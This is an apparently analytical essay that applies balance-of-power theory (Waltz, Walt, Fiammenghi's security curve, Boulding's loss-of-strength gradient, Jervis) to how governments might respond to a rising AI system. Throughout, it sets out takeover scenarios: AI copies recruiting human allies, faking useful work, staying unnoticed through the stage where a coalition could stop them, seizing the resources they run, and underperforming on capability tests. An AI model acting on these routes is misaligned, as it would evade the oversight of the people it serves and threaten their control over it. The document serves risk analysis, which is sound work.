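Real training runs have been much smaller. Outside estimates put the largest of 2025 at around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If one copy of such a model needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, the computing used to train it could run about 1.6 million copies for a year, slightly more than the number of Americans on active military duty. This estimate is rough because chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, while large companies own far more computing than a single training run uses. Amodei's 2026 essay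 also refers to millions of copies. The present figure is therefore probably about a hundredth of Karnofsky's, though he was describing a later and more capable system. His copies were also only a starting point, since they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Cold Takes argues that switching off servers might not stop the copies, because they could recruit human allies, by threats, deception or genuine promises, to rent servers and buy property for them. They could also stay on a company's own machines and produce convincing signs of useful work while doing something else. A fairly small amount of safe property might hold a very large number of copies, and the authorities might find it hard to detect because it would officially belong to the human allies.

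Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, and their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that if AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, what matters is how the total resources of AIs compare with those of humans. This is right, but he takes it as a premise that the systems work together to overthrow humanity, and argues that they could succeed. His numbers therefore show how large an AI power could become if its copies acted together.

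### Whether strength alone provokes alliances

If governments could measure all this and saw an AI's power growing, Waltz's theory implies that they would combine against it, whatever it seemed to want. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tested that idea in 2005 on the European great powers from 1495 to 1999. They found that coalitions tended to form against the leading land power when it was close to dominating the continent, but not when it was weaker. According to Fiammenghi's 2011 article, *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, the reaction came once a continental power held about one-third of the military resources in the system.

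This result only partly supports Waltz, since a state could be the strongest in Europe for decades without provoking a coalition. It does not prove Walt right either, because the powers that came close to dominance, such as Louis XIV's France and Napoleon's, were also attacking their neighbours. One-third may be the share at which strength alone alarms other states, or at which a ruler starts to think that conquest will work. Few states reached that share and then refrained from attacking others, so it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

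The pattern may also be peculiar to European land powers. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found much less balancing against the leading sea power, which usually wanted markets more than territory. *Research Summary* (Levy, 2022) describes an unsolved puzzle about other continents. Coalitions prevented any one state from dominating Europe for about a thousand years, but China's Warring States period ended when Qin conquered its six main rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BC. The last, Qi, stood aside while the other five fell, and ancient accounts say that Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister.

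Counting the states on each side can be a misleading way to judge whether balancing is working. During the Napoleonic Wars, many governments sided with France out of fear or in the hope of gaining territory. Austria fought almost alone in 1809, and Russia had little help on land in 1812 apart from the war in Spain. Yet France lost, because a few large states kept fighting. Fiammenghi compares counting states to judging a firm by the number of goods it sells instead of its profits. Russia's choice of side affected French security a great deal, while Denmark's hardly mattered. Against an AI system, the few governments with authority over large amounts of computing would matter most, and a treaty with a hundred signatures could achieve little without them.

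### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States without an equal, and Waltz expected that to change. In a line from 1993 that Fiammenghi quotes, he wrote that "hegemony leads to balance". But by 2009, when the United States accounted for about 43 per cent of the world's military spending, no group of great powers had formed a military alliance against it.

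Walt's explanation, much as for the Cold War, is that the other great powers did not feel very threatened by the United States, a distant country that did not want their land and had a fairly benign reputation. William Wohlforth, another American political scientist, argued in 1999 that the American lead was simply too large. Any opposing coalition would have had the usual problems of an alliance, whose members disagree, hold back and hope that others will do the fighting. The likely challengers were also neighbours of one another, so a Germany, Russia, China or Japan that armed itself to match the United States would have alarmed its neighbours long before it caught up.

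A third group of scholars replied that states did resist, but by milder means. Robert Pape and others called this soft balancing, the use of diplomacy, international institutions and economic pressure to delay a stronger state and make its actions more difficult. Their main example was the Iraq War, which France, Germany and Russia opposed at the United Nations. Turkey's parliament also refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory, but the invasion went ahead in March 2003. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks objected that these governments had ordinary reasons for what they did. Most Turks opposed the war, for instance, and Turkish leaders worried about its effect on the neighboring Kurdish regions. If any disagreement with Washington counts as soft balancing, the term explains very little.

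No single explanation seems to fit every country. Russia and China disliked American primacy but could do little about it, as Wohlforth would expect. His argument works less well for Western Europe. In 2010 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, urged European governments to spend more on their armed forces, and they declined. If they had been submitting only because they were too weak to resist, they would surely have welcomed the invitation. Fiammenghi thinks the Europeans did not see the United States as a threat and were content to let it pay for their security. Walt's theory explains their behaviour better. A dominant power could therefore avoid opposition from some states because they trusted it and from others because they had given up resisting.

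Levy and Thompson pointed out a gap in Wohlforth's answer. If American power was too great to oppose after 1991, other states should have combined against it earlier, while it was still rising. Fiammenghi replies that the Soviet Union was strong enough to offset American power during the Cold War. American primacy then came suddenly, and without anyone planning it, because the Soviet Union fell apart. By the time other governments could respond, the American lead was already too wide.

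### The security curve

Fiammenghi uses this case as one end of a general theory. He defines power as a state's share of all the capabilities in the system, and security as its chance of survival. Realists, the school to which Waltz and Walt belong, have long disagreed about whether more power makes a state safer. Fiammenghi argues that growing power first makes a state safer, then less safe, and finally safer again.

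A weak state benefits from every increase in power. It becomes a more useful ally and a harder target, and its rivals do not think it worth combining against. As it grows, its allies benefit less from its protection and start to worry about its control over them. Some leave, which encourages its enemies, and neutral states begin to fear that they will have to submit if it wins. Eventually the lost allies and new enemies outweigh the strength added by each further gain. The peak of the curve, which he calls the security threshold, is the point just before this happens. Germany passed it around 1900. It was much stronger in 1908 than in 1887, when Bismarck's treaties protected it, but much less safe.

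If the state keeps growing and survives, it reaches what he calls the absolute security threshold, where a coalition of all the other states could not defeat it. Resistance is then pointless, so the others bandwagon. He gives Macedon and Rome as historical examples. He borrows Levy and Thompson's figure of one-third of military capabilities for the security threshold. He lowers the absolute threshold from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent because alliances do not work perfectly.

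The point at which opposition fails depends heavily on that adjustment. If *p* is the leading power's share and *e* is the fraction of the other powers' combined strength that they can use together, they can match the leader as long as *e*(1 − *p*) is at least *p*. Opposition therefore fails once *p* exceeds *e*/(1 + *e*). Fiammenghi's 45 per cent implies that the coalition can use about 82 per cent of its strength. If it can use only 67 per cent, opposition fails when the leader has 40 per cent of the total. If it can use only half, opposition fails at one-third, the share at which the European powers usually began to combine, and there would be no middle stage in which a coalition is both willing to form and able to win.

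A figure of one-half would not be far-fetched for an alliance between the United States and China. Each would hold back large forces to guard against the other, and neither would want to share its best AI systems or reveal how it planned to attack the enemy's systems.

The curve is more precise than the evidence for it. The one-third figure comes from one study of European land powers, and Fiammenghi presents it as a first approximation. He takes the 45 per cent figure from Thompson's earlier definition of a nearly unipolar system. His theory also leaves out threat, so it cannot explain why other states might respond differently to two equally strong states. The theory is useful here mainly because it suggests that states that wait until a rising power frightens all of them may act too late, even if every one of them then wants to resist.

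### Where a rising AI would sit on the curve

If power is measured by what a system controls, a rising AI system would start at the bottom left of the curve, where growth attracts partners. As it becomes more capable, it gains customers and investment, and governments want it on their side. A decisive strategic advantage lies at the other end of the curve, somewhat beyond the absolute threshold. At that threshold, nobody can defeat the leading power, but it cannot necessarily dominate everyone. In Fiammenghi's account, the United States had passed the threshold by 2011 and still could not build in Iraq or Afghanistan the kind of community it had built in Western Europe. Governments that watched for signs that an AI could take over the world would therefore see them only after their last chance to stop it had passed.

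The middle stage is the only part of the curve where a coalition could beat the system, so the system would gain a great deal by passing through it unnoticed. States that rise openly lose allies at this stage and have to pay for arms races and wars. An AI that nobody recognised as a power in its own right would keep its customers, and their payments would keep funding its hardware. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AI systems mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and compares them to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a chance of winning.

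An AI system could also cross the middle range of power very quickly. Suppose it controls 5 per cent of the resources that matter and runs another 40 per cent on behalf of firms and governments. Its opponents nominally control the other 95 per cent. If the system takes over everything it runs, it will have 45 per cent and they will have 55, and by Fiammenghi's figures they can no longer win. Each resource it takes counts twice, because its opponents lose what it gains. Conquest has the same double effect, but Napoleon took years to conquer most of Europe, and everyone could see it happening.

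Fiammenghi also discusses deception, ideology and subsidies as ways for a state to reduce opposition while it grows. He expects deception to fail before long, as Hitler's did, because an expanding state reveals its aims by expanding. Subsidies can last longer, as American aid to Western Europe did after 1945, but they use resources the state could have spent on its own growth. An AI system might escape this trade-off because the services that made governments reluctant to oppose it would also earn money, much of which its developer would spend on more computing.

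Subsidies have another weakness, which would also apply to an AI. A would-be hegemon has much less reason to keep paying its rivals once they can no longer hurt it, so rivals who foresee this should refuse the money and resist early. The human allies in Cold Takes face the same problem when the AIs promise to treat them well after taking charge, since nobody could make the AIs keep the promise. But this reasoning only helps people who know roughly when they will lose the power to retaliate, and a finance minister who regards the system as a useful product has no reason to ask when it will stop being useful.

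A rising power may also decide to stop. After 1815 Britain declined to take territory on the European continent, stayed near the peak of the curve, and for most of the century could side with whichever power was weaker. An AI with modest aims might do the same. But it would have less reason than Britain to feel safe there, because its developer could replace it with a newer model and a rival system might overtake it within months.

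The figures of one-third and 45 per cent should not be applied to AI unchanged, because they describe shares of military strength among states that could each feed and equip their own armies. An AI system depends on electricity, new chips and people to repair its machines, so one that controlled half the world's computers but no power stations could be far easier to defeat than one would expect from its share. A system with a small share might still be impossible to defeat if its opponents could not fight, or even pay their soldiers, without using it.

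## Proximity and the lack of territory

Fiammenghi expresses a state's power as a percentage, as though the state could use all of it anywhere, whereas Walt counted proximity as a factor in threat mainly because force weakens with distance. Walt also noted in his book that neighbours have more to quarrel about, such as where a border runs. An AI system has no homeland, so it is unclear whether it counts as remote from every country or close to all of them.

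Thucydides describes how, in the winter of 415–414 BC, the small Sicilian city of Camarina had to choose between Syracuse, its powerful neighbour, and Athens, which had sent a fleet against Syracuse. *Do states align with or against the power they fear the most?* (The American Interest, 2017) recounts how the envoys from both cities based their arguments on distance. Hermocrates of Syracuse warned that Athens was far away, while a victorious Syracuse would be close by and would remember who had opposed it. Euphemus, speaking for Athens, replied that Syracuse's size and nearness made it the main threat to Camarina. That nearness made Syracuse more frightening but also harder to defy, and the Camarinaeans declared themselves neutral while quietly favouring it. They sent it troops in 413, when Athens was losing.

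### The loss-of-strength gradient

The economist Kenneth Boulding turned this idea into a model in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), which Walt cites. In its simplest form, a country's usable power at distance *d* is

*U*(*d*) = *H* − *c* × *d*

where *H* is its power at home and *c* is the power it loses with each unit of distance. Boulding called this rate of loss the loss-of-strength gradient.

Suppose country A has a home power of 100 and country B has 60. They are 6,000 kilometres apart, and each loses 10 for every 1,000 kilometres from home. At B's border, A can use only 40 against B's 60, so B is safe at home although it is weaker. The two are equal, with 50 each, at a point 5,000 kilometres from A and 1,000 from B.

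A could overcome B's advantage by raising its home power above 120. It could also reduce what it loses on the way, for example by keeping troops at a base near B. If it lost only 6 for every 1,000 kilometres, it would arrive with 64. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) explains that Boulding thought placing American forces in Europe was a more sensible way to improve the country's Cold War position than adding to its total strength.

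If the gradient were zero, A's power would be 100 at B's border and everywhere else, so B would not be stronger anywhere. Even a small lead would hold everywhere, because distance would no longer protect the weaker side. But a country with a home power of 5 would still have only 5 abroad. A spam filter, for example, runs in nearly every office in the world but threatens nobody because it has little power.

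Straight-line distance is too simple a measure of proximity even for armies. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1968 that several thousand extra miles of ocean add very little to the cost of a distant war, and that poor harbours and roads at the destination matter more. Demarest and colleagues distinguish distance in miles from cost distance, which is the time, money and other resources needed to move people and things. They also describe risk distance, the point beyond which it would be reckless to go on. These ideas suit software better than miles do, because a program can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second but cannot reach a computer across the room that isn't connected to anything.

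### Why sea powers met so little opposition

The best evidence that a non-territorial power can grow very strong without provoking an alliance against it comes from naval history. Levy and Thompson had already found that European states combined against a land power that came close to dominating the continent. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, they asked whether states also combined against the leading sea power, using about five centuries of great-power history beginning in the 1490s.

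They identified the leading sea power by its share of ocean-going naval strength, using warship counts that Thompson had published with George Modelski in 1988. The counts covered armed sailing ships in the early centuries, later battleships, and after 1945 aircraft carriers and missile submarines. Portugal led in the sixteenth century, the Netherlands in the seventeenth, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States after the Second World War.

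Levy and Thompson found that a bigger naval lead brought fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, the opposite of what should have happened if strength alone provoked alliances. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

Levy and Thompson start from what states most want to protect, their territory and their constitution. Large armies threaten both, because they can cross a frontier, occupy land, depose a government and impose a new political system. Sea powers have smaller armies and less reason to use them against other great powers. Levy and Thompson argue that a sea power builds its navy mainly to protect and expand trade, and that it is usually the leading economy as well, so it dominates markets instead of land. Other countries may resent the terms of trade, but they would resent an invasion far more. The English writer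 Norman Angell made this argument in 1915 to explain why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", which "does not encroach on social and political freedom".

*By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay by the historian Sarah Paine, gives an economic reason for the difference. Once countries had industrialised, they could gain power far more easily from manufacturing and trade than from wars that destroyed wealth, and the seas gave them access to trade.

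Other great powers also had reasons to side with the leader. It could help them against a dominant land power or an old rival, and they could profit from the trading system it ran. If it looked likely to win a war, they could hope for a share of the gains. Austria, Prussia and Russia all took British money to fight Napoleon while the Royal Navy had no serious competitor.

The pattern has exceptions. During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain, and Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a League of Armed Neutrality to protect their merchant ships from British searches.

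The findings are also open to more than one interpretation. Only four states led at sea in five centuries, so there are few independent cases. For much of that time a dangerous land power threatened its neighbours, which gave them a more urgent enemy than the Dutch or the British. After 1991 no such land power remained and the great powers still formed no alliance against the United States, but that is a single case. Wohlforth's argument about American primacy also predicts fewer alliances against a stronger leader, because other states may decide that resistance is hopeless. It explains less well why so many states joined the leader, though the hope of sharing in a victory is a reason to join a strong state whether or not one trusts it.

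In an earlier conference paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) wrote that the distinctive arrangements of the European and global systems of the last five centuries were "probably not generalizable to other systems". A world containing powerful AI systems would be a different system, so their results may not apply to it.

### Blagden's objections

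The political scientist David Blagden challenged the 2010 article in a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson in *International Security*, suggesting that geography might explain what they had credited to sea power. The water around Britain and the United States makes them hard to invade, and also makes it hard for them to invade anyone else. John Mearsheimer, another American realist, calls this "the stopping power of water". Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) contrast the two accounts in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*. Mearsheimer expects great powers separated by an ocean to fear each other less than those that can attack over land, whatever either side wants.

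Levy and Thompson's answer depends on what sea powers want, and their own cases give it mixed support. Portugal and the Netherlands led at sea from the European mainland, so a leading sea power does not have to be an island. But neither was safe there. Philip II of Spain took the Portuguese crown in 1580, and in 1672 Louis XIV's army overran much of the Netherlands while England attacked by sea. Japan is better evidence that aims matter, because its conquests in the 1930s and 1940s brought a coalition against it even though it is an island country. The sea powers that did best had water around them and also little interest in other great powers' land, so it is hard to tell how much each helped on its own.

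Whether the comparison with AI works depends largely on which side of this disagreement is right. If sea powers escaped opposition because they wanted markets rather than land, an AI system that wanted no land might escape it too. If they escaped it because water kept them away from other countries, the comparison suggests that an AI system would face opposition, since it can reach anyone with a network connection.

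Blagden also objected that navies can be used offensively. A fleet can land an army, shell a port or cut off a country's food. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, to keep the Danish fleet out of Napoleon's hands, and Denmark allied with France soon afterwards. Gartzke and Lindsay found that countries with navies that are large relative to their military spending fight farther from home and are more likely to start disputes, though they also receive more diplomatic recognition. All this is consistent with Levy and Thompson's argument, since Denmark was not a great power and they claimed only that sea powers threaten the territory of other states, especially other great powers, much less than land powers do.

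Blagden's remaining complaint was that the study left out internal balancing. A state that arms itself against the leading sea power without signing a treaty doesn't appear in a count of alliances. Germany built its battle fleet to offset British superiority at sea. More recently, China has built the world's largest navy by number of ships, largely with the American navy in mind. Levy and Thompson recognised that states respond to threats by arming as well as by allying, but the question in their title was about alliances. That limit is defensible, because a budget rarely reveals whom a government is arming against. But the leading sea power may have met much resistance that the study did not count. Similarly, a lack of treaties against an AI system would not prove that governments were doing nothing, since they might be securing their networks or keeping staff who could take over its work.

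Sea powers did meet determined opposition from each other. Levy and Thompson note that they threatened one another more than they threatened land powers. England and the Netherlands fought three wars between 1652 and 1674, although Levy found in separate research that domestic politics played a critical part in turning their commercial rivalry into war. Similarly, the first to oppose a rising AI system might be a rival developer losing customers to it rather than a foreign ministry.

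### Two readings of nearness

On a territorial reading of proximity, a threat is near if its land or army is near. An AI system has no land or army, so it scores close to zero. It would seem even less threatening than Britain did, since Britain had an army and an empire.

If proximity means access, a threat is near when it can easily use its power against its target. Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which power declines with distance, is close to zero for software. A model can do the same task for a customer in Nairobi as for one in Ohio, and people in both countries may already be using it in ministries, power companies and homes. By this measure, the model is closer than any neighbouring state, whose soldiers would first have to cross a border.

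Ships also bring power close to distant countries, but each ship can be in only one place at a time. Gartzke and Lindsay compare a battleship with the same guns fixed in concrete on the shore. The fixed guns control one place, and everyone knows they will stay there. The ship can threaten almost any coast, but its captain may leave if the fighting gets too dangerous. An AI system can be in thousands of places at once without leaving any of them, as long as there is enough hardware to run the copies.

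Papageorgiou and colleagues thought that proximity hardly mattered for digital threats. That makes sense when comparing two digital threats, because distance does not distinguish them. But a government may have to decide whether to worry more about an AI system or a hostile state across an ocean. On the access reading, the AI system is much nearer, so proximity is still relevant.

The gradient is not exactly zero, even for software. Passwords and disconnected networks make targets harder to reach, and jobs that need hands are harder to do. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, had to get into a network with no internet connection, and probably did so on a USB drive. Customers remove many of these obstacles when they give an AI agent their passwords so that it can do more for them.

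The risk of being caught could hold a system back more than cost. The system loses little if someone catches one copy in a network where it should not be, because the others keep running. But if the discovery led companies to inspect every other copy, all of them would be at risk. A cautious system might therefore stay out of networks it could easily enter.

Walt includes proximity mainly because power weakens with distance, which supports the access reading. If an AI system loses almost no power over distance, its lack of territory does not protect people from it. His point about border quarrels partly supports the territorial reading, since an AI system has no border to dispute. But it might still conflict with people over jobs, electricity or who makes decisions.

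Officials sometimes judge danger by access, as Egypt's neighbours did in the 1950s. Egypt had no land border with Jordan, but Jordanians listened to its radio station, Voice of the Arabs. In December 1955 its broadcasts encouraged riots that helped to keep Jordan out of the Baghdad Pact, an alliance that Britain supported. This was enough for King Hussein to conclude that Nasser could threaten his throne without sending troops.

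German governments, by contrast, regarded Russian gas mainly as trade, even though Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas imports in 2021 and so had some control over whether Germans could heat their homes. German policy changed decisively only after Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which was a territorial threat. Unlike the broadcasts from Cairo, the gas supply had not been openly hostile. Officials seem to treat access as proximity once they believe the other side is hostile, and as ordinary business until then.

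American troops in West Germany are an even clearer example. Around a quarter of a million lived there for much of the Cold War. Although no foreign army could have been closer, most West German leaders wanted them to stay. The government could also have asked them to leave, as France did in 1966. The Americans were out of France by the following spring. An invited outsider becomes much more dangerous if the country can no longer remove it. If a tax office has let its staff go because an AI system does their work, the government may be unable to remove the system.

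### Where the comparison with sea powers breaks down

Sea powers could rarely defeat another great power without help. The naval strategist Julian Corbett, whom Gartzke and Lindsay quote, explained that because "men live upon the land and not upon the sea", wars are nearly always decided by what an army can do on land. Britain needed Russian, Prussian and Austrian armies to beat Napoleon. Unlike a sea power, which usually stays outside the places where people live and work, an AI system may be doing people's work for them.

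Levy and Thompson argue that armies are frightening because they can occupy land, take resources, remove leaders and impose new institutions. Only occupying land strictly requires soldiers. An AI system that ran a country's payments could take its resources. If it also controlled police records and much of the news, it could help to remove a government. A system that drafted regulations and decided benefit claims would already be shaping institutions. People protect their territory largely so that they can decide such things for themselves. Sea powers generally let other great powers make these decisions for themselves, which is a large part of why those powers tolerated them.

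They were less restrained towards weaker states. The English East India Company came to Bengal in the seventeenth century to trade. It won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The nawab, Bengal's ruler, kept his title but lost control of his treasury. The Company took over a government once it had the power to do so and saw how profitable it would be.

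Outsiders have also taken over government functions by agreement. After the Ottoman Empire defaulted on its foreign loans, it accepted a Public Debt Administration in 1881, run mainly by representatives of its European creditors. This body collected taxes on salt, spirits and other goods inside the empire and eventually employed thousands of people. Many Ottomans resented it, but their government did not treat it as an invasion and continued to borrow from Europe. A government short of money or skilled staff might similarly agree to let an AI system take over some of its functions.

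Strong states may also be more exposed to AI than weak ones, which reverses the pattern with sea powers. Gartzke and Lindsay expect navies to have less influence over landlocked Kyrgyzstan than over Japan. A country's exposure to AI depends instead on how much of its life relies on networked computers, which is generally more in rich countries with modern armed forces. The great powers that could have led a coalition against naval dominance were the least threatened by it, whereas the countries best able to lead a coalition against an AI system might also be the ones that depended on it most.

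### Data centres and chip plants

Even a diffuse AI system depends on particular places. Its copies need data centres, which stand on somebody's land and use a great deal of electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, chiefly in Taiwan, and relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. *By Land or by Sea* reports that submarine cables carry 99 per cent of international communications traffic. Sea powers also depended on particular places. Their ships could move freely on the open ocean, but they needed dockyards and coaling stations and had to pass through narrow straits such as Malacca.

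Data centres make an AI system somewhat more territorial than it first appears. An official who had trouble imagining software as a neighbour could still understand a group of buildings that used as much power as a city. A coalition could inspect these buildings, cut off their electricity or attack them. But they stand on the territory of states, so an attack on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the United States.

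Most of the countries that a system affected would also be far from its hardware. In the earlier example, country B has a home power of 60 and loses 10 for every 1,000 kilometres, so it would have no power left against a data centre 6,000 kilometres away in country A. An AI system running there could still use nearly all its power inside B, so the distance would protect only the system.

B could reply with a cyberattack, which also takes little extra effort over a long distance. An attack would work best while the system depended on a few large sites. One copy of a trained model needs only a small part of a data centre, so the system could spread its copies over many buildings in several countries.

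A government might try to keep an AI system out by cutting its country off from the global internet. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international submarine cable in January 2022, people there relied on slow, limited satellite connections for about five weeks. A similar outage would do much more harm to a large trading economy, and it would not remove copies of the system already running in the country's own data centres.

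Control over chip production would work more slowly. If a coalition stopped deliveries from Taiwan, it would limit how far a system could grow, but the chips already in use would keep working for years. Stopping deliveries could therefore make a great difference early in the system's rise, but would do little once the system had the hardware it needed.

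## Offensive capability and dual use

Restricting the supply of chips would limit how many copies of an AI system could run, but not each copy's offensive capability, meaning how well it could attack a country. A poorer state may have more offensive capability than a rich one. In 1740 Prussia had a little over two million people, a fraction of Austria's population, but its kings had built an army of about 80,000. Frederick II used it that winter to invade Silesia, one of Austria's richest provinces. Japan in 1990 had the second-largest economy in the world but no bombers, aircraft carriers or long-range missiles, so it could not have conquered another country.

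An AI system's offensive capability can also differ sharply from its overall power. Ten copies that had found a way into a national payments system would have far more offensive capability than a million copies answering customers' questions, which would have hardly any. A country has to pay in full for a second armoured division, but once one copy of an AI system has worked out an attack, the others can use it at almost no cost. The system's offensive capability could therefore jump in a week even if its computing power had not changed.

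### Jervis's two questions

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, explains when military build-ups cause fear. The steps a state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe, even if nobody wants a war. Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

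He suggested measuring the first of these in money. Let *r* be the number of dollars a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose A spends *a* and B spends *b*, and their forces can both attack and defend. A is safe if *a* is at least *r* × *b*, and B is safe if *b* is at least *r* × *a*. Both conditions can hold only if *r* is 1 or less. If *r* is 0.5, A can spend 100 and B 60, and both are safe, since A needs only 30 and B needs 50. If *r* is 2, A needs 120 and B needs 200, so neither is safe. However much they spend, one can be safe only if the other is not.

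States can escape this if outsiders can recognise defensive forces. A peaceful state can then buy fortifications and leave out the tanks, and its neighbours have no reason to respond. Jervis combined the two questions to get four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states frighten each other by arming, and striking first may pay. | States still frighten each other, but both can usually be safe. |
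| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Defence is expensive, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | The safest case. Defence works and threatens nobody. |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right of the table. Walls and rivers made attack difficult, but the army that manned the walls could also march out. He stressed that beliefs about the balance between attack and defence matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 European generals were wrong about the effect of trenches and machine guns, and thought attack had the advantage. German leaders therefore saw Russia's mobilisation as a reason to strike at once, even though the Tsar's ministers could describe it as a precaution.

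AI belongs in the top row, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. For example, both must find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it. The column is harder to decide. An attacker on a computer network needs only one way in, and can use it until the owner closes it. But the owner has the source code and can have an AI search it for flaws before anybody else sees it. The ratio *r* may be well below 1 for a phone that updates itself overnight and far above 1 for an industrial controller that nobody can update without replacing it. Attack probably has the advantage for the next few years, while old equipment remains in use, and defence may gain it later.

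Jervis's reasoning therefore predicts a good deal of fear, but it assumes two states that each know whose forces they are looking at. It explains well why Washington and Beijing would worry about each other's AI, though it gives much less reason to expect either to worry about the AI itself, since each would count its own systems among its forces.

### Four abilities that would count as offensive

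The clearest recent evidence of offensive capability is in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability by having models try to break into practice networks called ranges. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models solved the institute's hardest range, in which the testers had not planted a flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". It argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. It advised connecting less equipment to the open internet and fixing flaws within hours. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency had also warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within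 two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

Outsiders can observe a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws if the developer lets them test the model. Companies also sell AI that uses this ability to review code, find bugs and carry out penetration tests, in which a customer pays someone to break into its network and explain how they did it.

An AI's ability to help make weapons is harder to judge from outside, because a developer that published its tests in full might be publishing instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with the support of some thirty governments, reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report came out in February,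 and models have improved since. But making a weapon takes more than knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993, it used a harmless strain meant for vaccines and made no one seriously ill. An AI could have corrected that mistake, but somebody would still have had to grow the bacteria. Knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon is also valuable to drug companies, which pay for it.

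Persuasion could threaten a country's sovereignty without violence by changing whom people vote for or what they will tolerate. Bengio and his colleagues reported that in experiments, AI-written material could change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written material. Such experiments mostly record opinions soon after a conversation, so they are weak evidence about how people would vote months later. The effect would also be very hard to see from outside, because conversations are private and a shift of one percentage point among ten million voters would look like ordinary politics. Businesses want the same ability for selling and fundraising, and patients may want a health coach that can talk them out of smoking.

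The last ability is control of machines and infrastructure. Testing a model by itself reveals little about this, because the danger depends on what the owner has connected it to. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. An AI system authorized to run a grid would not have to break in, and its offensive capability would grow each time the company retired an engineer who could run the grid without it. Outsiders could learn much of this from contracts and staffing figures, but most people would see it as ordinary automation.

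### Why nothing resembles tanks at a border

Dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, are much older than AI. In 1913 the German company BASF opened a plant at Oppau to make ammonia for fertiliser, and by 1915 the plant was supplying the army's explosives industry. BASF had to add new equipment and send its product to different customers, changes that a patient spy could have noticed. An AI system needs only a different instruction to go from repairing a network to attacking it, and it would run on the same servers and use about the same electricity.

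Tanks at a border are informative because moving them is expensive and slow, and because they have few peaceful uses. In the winter of 2021–22, anyone could buy satellite photographs of Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, and the American government warned for months that they would invade. Many European officials doubted it until the last days. Governments disagreed about what well over 100,000 soldiers in plain view would do, so they would surely disagree about what a general-purpose AI system was preparing to do.

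The build-up around Ukraine was also a change from the norm, and alarming changes prompt people to act. A general skill, however, is always present. If every leading model can break into networks, an official who learns that one model can do so has learned nothing about whether an attack is coming.

Evaluations such as the British ranges are the nearest substitute for satellite photographs. They can show that a new model has crossed some threshold, which is very useful, but testing ability is more like learning a tank's top speed than its location. A system with aims of its own might also do badly on purpose. Outsiders cannot test a model unless its developer releases it or shares it with evaluators, so the most striking offensive ability of 2026 came to light only when two companies decided to report it.

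### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Most secure communication on the internet starts with public-key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The keys rely on a mathematical operation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In the RSA method, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product would take far too long to be useful. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update is genuine or the bitcoin network check that an owner has approved a payment.

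An attacker who found a shortcut through the mathematics of a cryptographic method might read private messages or forge signatures. Programmers can correct a coding error and keep the same method, but if a mathematical shortcut is serious enough, users have to switch to a different method. Governments were already planning such a change because a large quantum computer could break the common methods. Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems that researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers as well. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June giving federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

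The National Security Agency, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, made the first official announcement of the new findings on Wednesday 2 December. The NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum methods, list everything that relied on vulnerable cryptography, require the new methods in every purchase and plan to replace hardware that they could not update. It also told them to remove several methods that the government had never approved for such networks, some of which are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken these methods.

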